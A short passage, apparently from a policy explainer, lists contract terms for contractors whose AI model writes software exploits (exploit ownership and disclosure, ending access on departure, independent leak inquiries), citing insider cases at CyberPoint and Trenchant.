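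- **New exploits.** The contract settles who owns the exploits that the model writes, who reports the flaws to the software's maker, and when the contractor deletes its copies.
- **Departures.** Access ends when someone leaves, and the contractor reminds that person in writing that its authorizations do not carry over to a new employer. CyberPoint gave such a warning, and it later became evidence against Baier.
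- **Leaks.** The contractor reports a suspected leak at once, and someone outside the team with access to the files investigates it. Trenchant put Williams in charge of its own inquiry, and he went on stealing.
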